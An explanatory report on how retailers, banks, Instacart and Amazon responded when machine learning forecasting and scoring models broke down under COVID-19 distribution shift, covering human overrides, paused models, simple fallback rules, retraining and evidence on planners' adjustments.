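# How firms fell back from machine learning models to human judgment in the COVID-19 shock

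## Why the models failed in 2020 and what firms could do about it

In March 2020 governments closed shops, schools and workplaces to slow the spread of COVID-19, and within days people were shopping, paying and borrowing differently. Many organizations serving them relied on machine learning models, programs that learn patterns from past data and use them to make predictions or decisions about new cases. Some of these models began to give bad answers. Firms could repair a model, work around it, or return the work to people and simpler methods.

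### What the models did in an ordinary week

Most of the work was routine. A large retailer needs a sales forecast for every product in every store. Fildes, Ma and Kolassa, in *Retail demand forecasting*, put the scale at 20 million forecasts a day, for 50,000 products in each of 400 stores. Ordering software takes each forecast, subtracts the stock on hand, adds a safety margin and places an order. At that volume, a human planner can look at only a small fraction of the forecasts.

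In finance, a lender's model turns a loan application into an estimated chance that the borrower will miss payments, and the lender compares that score with a cutoff. A payments model scores each transfer as the customer makes it and flags the suspicious ones for an analyst. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019) reports a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. Two thirds of the 106 firms that replied already used machine learning in live business, most often against money laundering and fraud and in dealing with customers. Some also used it for credit risk, pricing and insurance underwriting. (Firms with no machine learning probably replied less often, so the true share was likely lower.)

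### Why they need the future to resemble the past

Engineers build a machine learning model by collecting past cases with known outcomes and running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those outcomes. They then test the model on other past cases. A good test score is evidence that the model works for the period the data came from, and it applies to later periods only if they are similar. Sometimes the builders write an assumption of this kind into the model themselves. McKinsey's *Leadership's role in fixing the analytics models that COVID-19 broke* describes an energy company whose data scientists had assumed that oil prices would never fall below zero, but in 2020 crude fell to about −$30 a barrel.

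Distribution shift is a change in the world that makes new cases differ from the data a model learned from. It has two forms, and how to repair the model depends on which one occurred. Data drift is a change in P(x), how often each kind of input x appears, while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the chance of each outcome y given the inputs. Researchers often call these "virtual drift" and "real concept drift", as *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) does.

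Amazon searches are an example of data drift. The products people searched for most changed within days, according to a May 2020 article by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review, excerpted by The Living Library. Rael Cline, chief executive of Nozzle, called it "an incredible transition in the space of five days". Suppose a model predicts what a shopper will buy after a given search, and most of the searches it now handles used to be rare. What it learned about those searches may still be true, but it learned it from few examples, so its errors grow.

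French electricity demand is a cleaner and better-measured case of concept drift. EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts demand mainly with generalized additive models, which add up one smooth curve for each input, such as the temperature or the time of year. These inputs were normal in March 2020, but nonessential businesses had shut, so the same weather on the same day of the week no longer meant the same demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) shows that the daily pattern of demand in France and Italy came to resemble a Saturday's. The models' average error, usually around 1%, rose to around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts. An error of that size matters because there is little capacity to store electricity, so producers plan their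 output around the forecast. The three researchers work for EDF, so the paper is a user's own account of its models failing.

After data drift alone, what the model learned may still hold. *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) points out that training a new model from scratch in that case throws away useful knowledge. After concept drift, the old relation is wrong and more of the same data will not help. Real cases tend to mix the two. Early in the pandemic, retail shoppers bought unusual things and also responded differently to familiar promotions. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma, in *Post-script*, a 2021 update to their review of retail forecasting, mention enormous jumps in sales when shops put staples like olive oil on promotion.

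### How long a forecast takes to catch up

Many forecasts do correct themselves as new data arrive. The trouble is how long that takes, and a formula much older and simpler than most machine learning is enough to show it. In simple exponential smoothing,

new forecast = a × latest sales + (1 − a) × old forecast

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster picks. Say a product has sold 100 units a week for years, so the forecast is 100. Sales then jump to 200 a week and stay there. With a = 0.1, the first update gives 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 100 = 110. Each further update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n updates the forecast is short by 100 × 0.9ⁿ units. With a = 0.5 the gap halves every time.

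| Updates since the jump | Forecast with a = 0.1 | Forecast with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 150 |
| 2 | 119 | 175 |
| 3 | 127 | 188 |
| 10 | 165 | 200 |
| 15 | 179 | 200 |
| 16 | 181 | 200 |

With the slow setting, the forecast takes 16 weekly updates to come within 20 units of true sales, so if the updates start in mid-March they run into July. With the fast setting, it takes 3. If the shop orders exactly what the formula forecasts, its shortfalls total about 1,000 units in the slow case and 200 in the fast one.

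Even that overstates how well the formula works, because it assumes that the shop records the demand it fails to meet. If a shop stocks 100 units and customers want more, it records sales of 100 and the forecast does not rise. This is why Fildes, Kolassa and Ma say retailers had to mark the zero sales during stock-outs as invalid before using the data.

The drawback of the fast setting is that it overreacts to noise. If sales are steady at 100 and one odd week comes in at 140, the next forecast is 104 with a = 0.1 but 120 with a = 0.5, so the shop using the higher value orders 20 units too many. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, interprets a as the fraction of the latest error that the forecaster attributes to a lasting change in the level of sales, with the rest treated as a one-time event. In practice a usually lies between about 0.1 and 0.3, according to Portland State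 University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*. That range is sensible when most surprises are one-time events, but in spring 2020 many of them reflected lasting changes.

A shock that ends is even harder to handle. If sales return to 100 after eight weeks at 200, the slow forecast has only reached 157 by then. It is now too high, and it needs another ten updates to come back within 20 units of actual sales. Machine learning models have far more than one number to adjust, but anyone who updates them must also choose how heavily to weight recent data. Obst and colleagues say that every adaptive forecasting method must trade quick reaction to a break against good performance in stable periods.

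### Five things a firm could do

The least disruptive response is the override, where a person replaces or adjusts a model's output while the model keeps running. EDF's experts did this, and banks made similar adjustments, called overlays, to their estimates of loan losses. Overriding keeps whatever the model still gets right, but it takes a lot of staff time. If only 1% of a big retailer's 20 million daily forecasts need attention, that is 200,000 corrections a day, so planners can override forecasts for only a few important products or adjust whole groups at once.

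A firm can also pause a model, which means not using its output for a time. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* (2020), Jeffrey Camm and Thomas Davenport interviewed data science and analytics directors and found companies pausing their demand-forecasting models. Some firms paused models for reasons other than failure. McKinsey describes banks in one European country that moved their sales staff to helping customers with online banking and emergency loans, so the banks had no use for the tool those staff had used to choose which products to recommend.

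When a firm paused its model, somebody still had to decide how much to order, so the firm often switched to a simple rule. One that Camm and Davenport heard was "What did we ship yesterday?", which is the smoothing formula with the parameter *a* set to 1. This rule catches up with a jump in demand after a single update, but it also carries every random fluctuation into the next order. That tradeoff can be worthwhile for a few chaotic weeks.

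Lenders could also leave the model unchanged and tighten their lending policy. JPMorgan Chase began to require a score of at least 700 from mortgage applicants, including those refinancing, and a down payment of at least 20% from home buyers. An executive at another company told Camm and Davenport that the company modeled its customers as it had before the pandemic and added "an extra risk factor". A stricter cutoff is quick to impose and needs no new data, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate, and it denies loans to some applicants who would have repaid.

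Finally, a firm can retrain its model by fitting it again on newer data. Instacart, the American grocery delivery company, did this when its predictions became less accurate. The EDF researchers took a more careful approach. They kept the curves their model had learned from 2012 to 2019 and used a statistical procedure called a Kalman filter to re-estimate each curve's weight with every new observation. They set the filter to allow an abrupt change when lockdown began and only gradual changes afterwards. Since Italy had locked down about a week before France, they also used Italian data to anticipate the French drop. They report accuracy close to the pre-pandemic level, but they tested the method on past data, using observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so it would probably have been somewhat less accurate in live use. The method also relied heavily on human judgment, since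 people chose the break date and decided that Italy was a fair guide to France.

A firm can retrain a model only after it sees new outcomes. A shop has its sales figures the next morning, but a lender may wait many months to learn which new loans go bad. The new data may also describe conditions that are about to end. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) reports that French electricity demand rebounded almost to its old level soon after the restrictions lifted. Even when given the actual lockdown dates in hindsight, the paper's model struggled to capture the break. In credit, McKinsey notes that bank leaders in 2020 saw far fewer missed payments than such high unemployment would normally bring, because government aid was helping borrowers keep up. A model retrained on those months would underestimate how much unemployment increases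 missed payments, and its forecasts would be too optimistic once the aid stopped.

### What a fallback needs

A fallback is the process an organization uses when it does not rely on the model, whether that is human judgment, a simple rule or an older system. Fallback capability is everything the organization needs to run that process at an acceptable standard:

- skills, meaning people who can make the forecast or judge the loan themselves, an ability that may fade without practice
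- staff, in numbers that match the volume of decisions
- tools, such as a screen where a planner can enter an order or an older scoring system that still runs
- data that are fresh enough and in a form a person can read
- authority, so that someone may stop the model and knows that the decision is theirs

A firm can have some of these and still be unable to fall back on human judgment. A bank with ten excellent underwriters has the skills for manual lending but far too few staff to review a hundred thousand applications.

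The 2019 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority shows some of the safeguards UK financial firms had before the pandemic. The most common were alerts that flag unusual behavior to employees and requirements that a person approve the model's decision before it takes effect. Some applications had back-up systems or kill switches. In 40% of use cases, the firm had set limits that switch the model off automatically if it produces undesired outputs. Most of these safeguards help a firm notice a problem or stop the model, but only back-up systems and, to a degree, human approvers help it do the work afterwards. In about half the cases, firms also checked the model's results against those of a model without machine learning, which could serve as a fallback if the firm kept it running.

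### How widespread the trouble was

The best measure comes from a survey that the Bank of England ran in August 2020. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign with UK operations, which together held around 88% of all UK bank assets. About 35%, or roughly nine banks, said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their models. Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi (2021) later added, in *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*, that another 8% had reported an improvement. The Bank attributes the damage to large movements in variables such as unemployment, which forced banks to recalibrate traditional models as well.

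Half of the banks saw machine learning and data science as more important to their future operations than before the pandemic, and none saw them as less important. This is compatible with the 35% figure, because a bank can need more automation even while its credit model is unreliable. Customer enquiries had surged, and between March and October 2020 businesses made more than 1.6 million applications under a single government-guaranteed loan scheme, some of which banks processed with machine learning. The 2022 edition of the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* says that use of the technology had continued to increase.

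These numbers are limited evidence for the conclusions that rest on them. Each bank counts equally regardless of size, the banks received the questions through their own supervisors, and the answers covered data science in general as well as machine learning. Banks could only report an effect as small or large, so a fraud model that was slightly off for a week and a credit model that was useless for months might look the same. The results also do not separate data drift from concept drift. Bholat and colleagues say that both occurred, but they define concept drift as a change in the "statistical properties of the data", which would cover either.

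The bigger gap on fallback is in the questionnaire, which the Bank printed in full. Its eight questions cover the number of applications, their funding, their importance, planned investment, problems and opportunities, and outside suppliers. None covers whether a bank overrode or paused a model or went back to manual work, or how well that went. Some banks did report that the pandemic had made it harder to hire and keep skilled staff, but this is only indirectly relevant to fallback. The Bank also did not ask again about the safeguards it had covered in 2019, so the results don't show how many automatic switch-offs tripped that spring or who did the work when they did.

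## Retail and consumer-goods planners: simple rules and judgment in place of machine learning forecasts

The Bank of England's survey does not show who did the work when a bank stopped trusting its model. The evidence is somewhat better for retailers and the manufacturers that supply them. In spring 2020, several managers told interviewers what they were doing in place of their usual forecasts, and researchers have measured how well planners correct forecasts since the 1980s. But most of those measurements come from ordinary years, so few cover the conditions the managers described.

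### How a planning team turns a forecast into an order

Demand planners usually start with a system forecast, a number that software produces for each product, and then decide whether to change it. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes this process at a drug maker, a food maker, a household-goods maker and a retailer. At the start of each period, staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production compared the system forecast with promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock figures and news from customers, and agreed on a final forecast.

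The order depends on the final forecast. Suppose the system forecasts 1,000 cases, but marketing is planning a promotion and those at the meeting agree on 1,300. With 400 cases in stock and a safety margin of 200, the firm orders 1,100 cases instead of 800. Raising the forecast by 30% therefore raises the order by almost 38%, and mistaken adjustments are magnified in the same way.

The manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another, probably because it had far more forecasts to review. So planners routinely overrode the software long before 2020, but they had not previously faced system forecasts that were badly wrong for a large share of products at once.

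### What firms did in spring 2020

Every analytics manager Camm and Davenport interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review said their firm first reacted by switching from predicting demand to reporting it, whether sales had collapsed, as they had for clothing, or soared, as they had for toilet paper. Dan Rogers, a director at 84.51°, the analytics subsidiary of the supermarket group Kroger, said entire teams were working on reports of what was happening, and executives were asking for them weekly or even daily instead of monthly or quarterly. A manager at a global consumer-goods company had given up on detailed forecasts and was "just trying to get the shapes of the distributions right".

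Meanwhile, firms put their demand-forecasting models on hold. One manager joked that the automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". If a model counts a closed clothing shop's zero sales as zero demand, its forecast for the reopening will be too low and the shop will order too little. Even the slow smoothing formula (a = 0.1), starting from 100 units a week, would forecast only 43 after eight weeks of zero sales.

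Besides looking at what they had shipped yesterday, firms used moving averages, which forecast the next period as the average of the last few. If sales jump from 100 to 200 a week, a four-week average gives 125, then 150, 175 and 200. After four weeks it includes no sales from before the jump, whereas the smoothing formula always keeps a trace of the old level. Planners can also check a moving average in a spreadsheet. But it ignores seasons and promotions, which is a serious flaw in a normal year, though perhaps a tolerable one in April 2020.

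Some people in the trade doubted that this was wise. In the debate under RetailWire's *Will old-time retailing skills fix the supply chain mess created by COVID-19?* (2020), the opening contributor suggested ignoring the demand plan and restocking by simple rules, such as refilling each product to a fixed level or reordering whatever had sold. Suresh Chaganti replied that it was "inconceivable to manually analyze every single SKU" (stock keeping unit, a single product line). Andrew Blatherwick thought modern software could recognize an exceptional spike and would still beat a fully manual process. Richard Hernandez, who was dealing with the problem at work, described adjusting an old warehouse system to get orders out and taking daily calls about half-filled deliveries, though no human or machine forecast would have fixed the deliveries.

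One consumer-goods manager told Camm and Davenport that the company's data team fell back on its hurricane models once it had a better idea of what was going on. The choice makes sense, because people stock up before a storm much as they did before lockdown. But a hurricane is short and usually hits one region, so the models were probably little help with a shock that hit everywhere and lasted for months.

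Executives at the carmaker Ford lost interest in the standard dashboards and asked for custom analyses, such as one of rail delays at the Mexican port of Veracruz. Ford's analysts turned to trip data from connected cars, air pollution levels and car-related internet searches to judge demand. Craig Brabec, the company's director of global data insights and analytics, acknowledged that some of these might correlate with car sales without predicting them. Planners could still use them to see whether the market was reopening, which was especially useful when the previous year's figures were useless.

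Many other companies kept their automated models running and monitored them. At the clothing maker Hanesbrands, Lydia Hassell oversaw more than 100,000 machine learning models for product demand. Her team relied on exception reports, which list the models with outlying results, and began running them weekly or more often instead of monthly. These reports let a small team supervise that many models, but running them more often means more to read. If each report listed 1% of the models, the team would have more than 4,000 entries a month to read instead of 1,000, before counting the extra outliers that a pandemic brings. Hassell used the reports to update and test new models for 2021. Camm and Davenport don't mention whether Hanesbrands kept basing its production on the old models in the meantime.

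Walmart also seems to have kept using its forecasting program. In April, The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don’t work* (2020) reported that COVID-19 had disrupted the software that helps Walmart's managers predict how many diapers and garden hoses to stock. A supply chain manager, speaking anonymously, told The Verge that the program had "become more dynamic" and that staff were looking at it more often. This is evidence of closer checking, but he didn't say that anyone was overruling the program's recommendations or that Walmart had switched it off.

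In the same article, Joel Beal, co-founder of the analytics company Alloy, gives the clearest 2020 account of a person correcting an order. A supplier's sales at a major retailer rose 40% in March, and the retailer placed a huge order for April. The supplier knew that demand had already crashed and told the retailer not to buy so much, and the retailer adjusted. The retailer's forecast was wrong, and the person with the information to correct it worked for the supplier. Beal named neither company and sells tools for this kind of problem, so this is an anecdote from an interested party, but it is more specific than most of what managers said that spring.

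These accounts do not show how well the fallbacks worked, because none gives an error rate for the paused models or their replacements. They cover a few firms, mostly large ones, and come largely from managers describing their own departments a few months into the crisis. A director would probably not volunteer that the moving average had done worse than the model.

### Forecast value added

Planners have a standard measure of whether an adjustment was worth making. Forecast value added is the model's error minus the adjusted forecast's error, ignoring in both cases whether the forecast was too high or too low:

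forecast value added = |model forecast − sales| − |adjusted forecast − sales|

A positive result means the planner helped. In an invented example from the spring of 2020, a planner expects panic buying and raises the forecasts for two products.

| | Disinfectant | Flour |
|---|---|---|
| Model forecast | 100 | 150 |
| Adjusted forecast | 180 | 220 |
| Actual sales | 170 | 130 |
| Model error | 70 | 20 |
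| Adjusted error | 10 | 90 |
| Forecast value added | +60 | −70 |

Across the two products the planner loses 10 units of accuracy, despite being right about the one where the model was furthest off.

The formula also implies that an adjustment in the wrong direction always makes a forecast worse, while one in the right direction improves it as long as it is less than twice the correction needed. The disinfectant forecast was 70 units too low, so any increase of less than 140 would have improved it, but the flour forecast was only 20 units too high, so a cut had to be less than 40 to help. When a model is far off, a rough guess in the right direction is enough to improve the forecast, which is probably the best argument for overriding forecasts in March 2020.

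### Planners' record in ordinary years

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the best-known field study of planners' changes to forecasts, compared over 60,000 forecasts with actual demand at four companies. The changes made forecasts more accurate on average at three of them. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

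The 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues gives the errors in detail, though its figures may differ slightly from those in the published article. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual sales, with extreme values trimmed. The first column is for the naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales.

| Forecasts that planners changed | Naive forecast | System forecast | Adjusted forecast |
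|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, cut | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, cut | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Cutting forecasts worked well everywhere, but raising them doubled the error at the retailer, where about half of the increases were in the wrong direction. Percentage errors exaggerate the difference between cuts and increases, because a forecast can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount. For the manufacturers, the median error after an increase fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so the harm came from a minority of large errors.

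At the retailer, the naive forecast, which repeated last week's sales, was more accurate than both the system forecast and the planners' version in a normal period. Firms that fell back on a similar rule in 2020, "What did we ship yesterday?", may therefore have lost less accuracy than one would expect. However, the software in these four companies used smoothing and similar methods, and a good machine learning model should be harder to beat.

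*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied a much larger dataset of 30 million machine learning forecasts from 2019, the year before the pandemic, at a large European retailer. Each forecast covered one product in one store on one day. Planners made large increases to the forecasts more often than large cuts, and the increases were often inaccurate. The cuts were generally better, but there were too few of them for the planners' changes to improve accuracy on average.

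*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of products. It also found only weak evidence that planners were using relevant information the algorithm lacked, which counts against the view that planners contribute outside knowledge.

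### When overrides make money

Two experiments measured profit directly, which matters because a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily earn a firm more. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the first, which Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's tool flagged slow-selling parts for removal from stores, and its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. Over 12 months and across more than 30,000 products, the retailer honored those rejections in some stores and ignored them in others, with the researchers assigning the stores at random. The stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable.

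For parts new to the market, though, the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23%. These parts were too few to change the total. Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the gain to the fact that a new part has no sales history, while buyers can ask the manufacturer how it is selling through car dealers, who handle warranty repairs.

The second experiment had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and profit was 4.92% higher on average than with no human intervention. The web appendix covers 24 merchants and 17,476 products, and almost all of the net gain came from the fifth of products with the highest gross margin. On some low-margin products, the merchants' changes reduced profit.

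The appendix also has a useful test of whether adjusting is worthwhile. Write ε for the algorithm's error (forecast minus demand) and η for the merchant's adjustment. The error after adjustment is ε + η, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The covariance term is negative when merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. Adjusting reduces the error variance only if that term outweighs the variance the adjustments add, which requires cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η). At the parts chain, var(η) was 2,361 and cov(ε, η) was −2,065, so the error variance fell by about 1,768. The ratio of the two figures, ignoring the sign, is 0.87, which means that for each unit the merchants added, the algorithm's forecast was on average about 0.87 units too low. Adjusting reduces the variance when this ratio is above 0.5,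 which is the "less than twice the correction needed" rule applied to thousands of adjustments together.

One experiment lost money and the other made money, plausibly because a buyer who rejects a recommendation discards the whole calculation, while a merchant who changes a forecast adds one piece of knowledge and leaves the rest to the algorithm. The tasks differed too, so this is a guess. If it is right, a firm in 2020 would have done better to raise the forecast and let its ordering software run than to write the orders by hand.

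### Did planners have an advantage in a lockdown?

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) retells the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic argument for overriding a model. A statistical model may predict very well who goes to the cinema, but anyone who learns that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person. Likewise, a lockdown order is a reason to ignore a model's sales forecasts for every clothing shop in the country. John Aloysius, a supply chain professor at the University of Arkansas, made the same point in 2020, telling Supply Chain Dive that people could read the news and expect sales of cleaning supplies to rise and sales of clothes to fall, while the forecasting system could not.

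*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) is a theoretical analysis of a person who sets a limit on an algorithm's decision and otherwise leaves it alone. The limit usually adds nothing when the algorithm keeps improving with more data. It can help when the algorithm lacks some knowledge of the market, assumes the wrong relationship between variables, or uses contaminated data. Retailers in 2020 arguably had all of these problems. Setting a limit also takes little work, because one planner can cap the orders for a whole category without forecasting any single product.

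But people can know that demand will rise without knowing by how much, and Aloysius conceded that the humans didn't "really know what's going to happen" either. In a 1993 experiment included in Feddersen's review, students were slower than exponential smoothing to detect that a series had moved to a new level, and they also saw patterns in random noise. Other experiments found that people overreact when conditions are stable and underreact when they are unstable. The students had only the numbers, though, while a planner in March 2020 could also use the news.

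*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment in which human intervention improved machine learning forecasts most at long horizons with low uncertainty. Intervention was least likely to help at short horizons with high uncertainty, the conditions supermarkets faced when restocking in March 2020.

Planners probably beat the models in the first weeks, when the models' errors were enormous and the direction of demand was obvious from the news. Their advantage should have shrunk quickly after that. Evidence from normal times also suggests that clothing planners, who had to cut forecasts, were better placed than grocery planners, who had to raise them. But some retailers did well by relying on software. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) cites research crediting AI-based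 planning with a 50% increase in the in-stock rate for essential products at the Chinese retailer JD.com in February 2020.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to compare the overrides planners made during 2020 with the forecasts they replaced. The closest evidence is in Inside Logistics' *Pandemic puts paid to demand planning*, which reports figures from e2open, a planning-software vendor. Demand-planning error rose by more than 20% during the pandemic, and companies lost half the value added by their planning investments. These figures cover planning as a whole, so they don't separate model errors from errors in planners' overrides.

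Such a study would be hard to do even with a retailer's full records. A firm that paused its model may have no model forecast to compare with the planner's. Empty shelves can also distort the comparison, because recorded sales then understate demand. Suppose the model forecasts 100 units, the planner raises this to 180, customers want 200, and the shop can get only 120. Judged by the 120 recorded sales, the planner appears to have made the forecast worse by 40 units, when the change actually brought it 80 units closer to demand.

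### Later waves and newer models

By September 2020 grocers were preparing for a second wave of COVID-19, while their models still handled the first poorly. In Marketplace's *Grocers are scrambling to face another pandemic panic*, Rudi Leuschner of Rutgers University said retailers were relying on human intuition. Julie Niederhoff of Syracuse University warned that people tend to overcorrect, so shops might overstock and waste money and warehouse space. Her warning fits the field evidence on raised forecasts, and planners who remembered the empty shelves of March had reason to order too much.

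Planners may now respond even more strongly to a failing model. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. Managers made larger adjustments after errors from an AI system than from a traditional one, even when the two performed identically. They adjusted less as the system improved.

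The researchers advise planners to adjust the system's forecast only when they know of a special event that it doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike. A lockdown meets that condition on its first day. Some weeks later, the sales data include its effects, and a planner who still adds a margin for it may be counting them twice.

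## Instacart and Amazon: repairing the models instead of handing decisions back

Instacart and Amazon each had systems covering hundreds of millions of items, and both companies kept them running in 2020. A planner with only a few hundred products can read the news, phone a supplier and write the orders by hand. As far as the public record shows, the big decisions staff at the two companies made that spring were mostly about how the models should work and within what limits.

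### What Instacart's model predicts

Instacart's customers order groceries in an app, and a worker called a shopper collects them from an ordinary store. Instacart can't reserve the goods, so eggs that were on the shelf when the customer ordered may be gone when the shopper arrives. The company's availability model estimates the probability that a shopper will find a given product in a given store. If the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement in advance.

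Instacart learns whether a prediction was right as soon as a shopper scans the product into the cart or marks it "not found", and it uses each result to update its predictions. But shoppers produce only millions of these results a day and the catalog is hundreds of times larger, so most items have few results or none. Also, once the app hides an item that seems to be sold out, nobody orders it, so Instacart may not learn that it is back unless the retailer reports it.

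### The fall from 93% to 61%

Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the accuracy metric for Instacart's model fell from 93% to 61% after customers began stockpiling toilet paper, wipes, eggs and cheese in mid-March 2020. By early June it was back to about 85%, a recovery of about three quarters of the drop.

It isn't entirely clear what the metric measured. Vanian describes it as a way to evaluate how many items shoppers find. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* (2020), the company's chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, mentions a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found. If these are the same measure, it depended on what stores had in stock as well as on the model. A perfect model could have kept it high by hiding everything that had sold out. But it would also have risen as stores restocked,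 even with a poor model, so some of the recovery to 85% may be due to fuller shelves.

### The repair and its costs

Instacart began by training the model on less data. Sharath Rao, its machine learning director, told Vanian that the company had gone from several weeks of data to ten days at most, trading volume for "freshness". Schaaf describes a cut from 30 days to one week, and sometimes to three days. The two accounts may describe different stages of the repair.

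A simplified example shows what Instacart gained and lost. Suppose shoppers look for one product in one store once a day, and the forecaster uses the share of recent attempts that succeeded. In the middle column, the true chance of finding the product was 95% until five days ago and has been 20% since. The last column gives the typical error (the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n)) for n attempts in a calm period, when the true chance p stays at 80%.

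| Data used | Average estimate five days after the drop to 20% | Typical error in a calm period |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 83% | 7 points |
| 10 days | 58% | 13 points |
| 3 days | 20% | 23 points |

The short windows catch up sooner but are much noisier. They also make it hard to learn weekly patterns, since ten days include only one or two Saturdays. Instacart's real model combines many inputs and can learn from similar products, so its errors would differ from these. Still, the cut probably hurt its predictions most for rarely bought items.

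Instacart also scored items more often. Scoring means running the trained model on the latest inputs to get new probabilities, without retraining it. According to Vanian, the company went from scoring every three hours to every hour, so that customers would see a sold-out product disappear sooner. This required more computing. Schaaf says that Instacart doubled the rate and more than doubled the number of products scored, which implies over four times as many scores a day. The benefit was smaller than the schedule suggests, because the old system took several hours to get a shopper's mark into the scores that customers saw.

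Finally, engineers retuned the model's hyperparameters, which are settings people choose before training, such as how complex a pattern the model can learn. Rao compared this to a pilot pressing the right buttons during a storm. Retuning takes skilled staff, and settings that suit ten chaotic days may be wrong for a calmer month. Ten days also provide little data for testing the settings.

The engineers had to keep making changes, because protests over the killing of George Floyd altered shopping patterns and store hours again in the week before Vanian's article. Instacart also had to adjust other models. Queues outside shops and changing opening hours had made its estimates of how many orders it could deliver less accurate, so it began recalculating them every two minutes.

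Instacart has not published how much each change contributed, or how the repaired model compared with a simple fallback such as trusting the last shopper's mark. That rule would have needed almost no computation and might have done quite well for popular items in April 2020, but it would have been little help for the many items without a recent mark.

### Limits and thresholds set by people

Stores were rationing goods like toilet paper and flour, and a model could only have inferred their limits from orders that went wrong. So Instacart built a tool that let retailers submit their maximum quantities, and the app then applied each retailer's limits. The system came to cover more than 350 retail partners and over 25,000 stores. The information came from people outside the company, as it did with the supplier who talked a retailer out of a huge order that April.

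Staff also have to choose how sure the model must be before the app offers an item. Suppose the model puts the chances of finding three products in a store at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, but stockpiling has cut the true chances to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the app offers all three, and shoppers find 57% of them on average. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the third product, and shoppers find 70% of the other two. The customer sees fewer products but is disappointed less often. By Instacart's own analysis, customers whose orders arrive complete are twice as likely to order again as those with many items missing.

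Raising the threshold helped in that example because the scores were too high but still in the right order. It would do harm if toilet paper, usually easy to find, still had the highest score when it had become the hardest product to find. Instacart's engineers therefore built thresholds they can set separately for each retailer, location and category, and they describe using them to restore the balance while the model catches up. They don't say when they began using these thresholds, which may have been too late for the first wave.

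The later redesign dealt with the tradeoff between volume and freshness more directly, by splitting the prediction into three parts. The general part estimates an item's usual availability from 7 to 180 days of marks. A week may be enough for bananas in a busy store, while a rare product may need half a year of marks from stores across the country. The trending part estimates how far availability over the last half day to 30 days departs from that baseline. The real-time part uses the latest mark and the time the item has usually taken to come back into stock, but it covers only the roughly 1% of items with a mark from the past ten hours. Instacart scores the other items less often and reports a cut of about 80% in computing costs. It also reports better predictions, but gives no figure comparable to the 93% of early 2020.

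### How Amazon automated its buying

Amazon once relied on employees called vendor managers to forecast demand for a brand's products, negotiate prices and place orders. The company's own history, Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, describes how algorithms took over. By 2011 senior leaders had decided that staff with spreadsheets could not keep up with the company's growth. Amazon then ran months-long randomized trials, starting with media products, in which algorithms managed some products and people managed others. Staff could override the algorithms but did so only a small percentage of the time.

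Someone at a high-level meeting then proposed automating these categories completely, and someone else replied, "All hell will break loose". Amazon went ahead around 2014. It says products were in stock more often and costs fell, but gives no figures.

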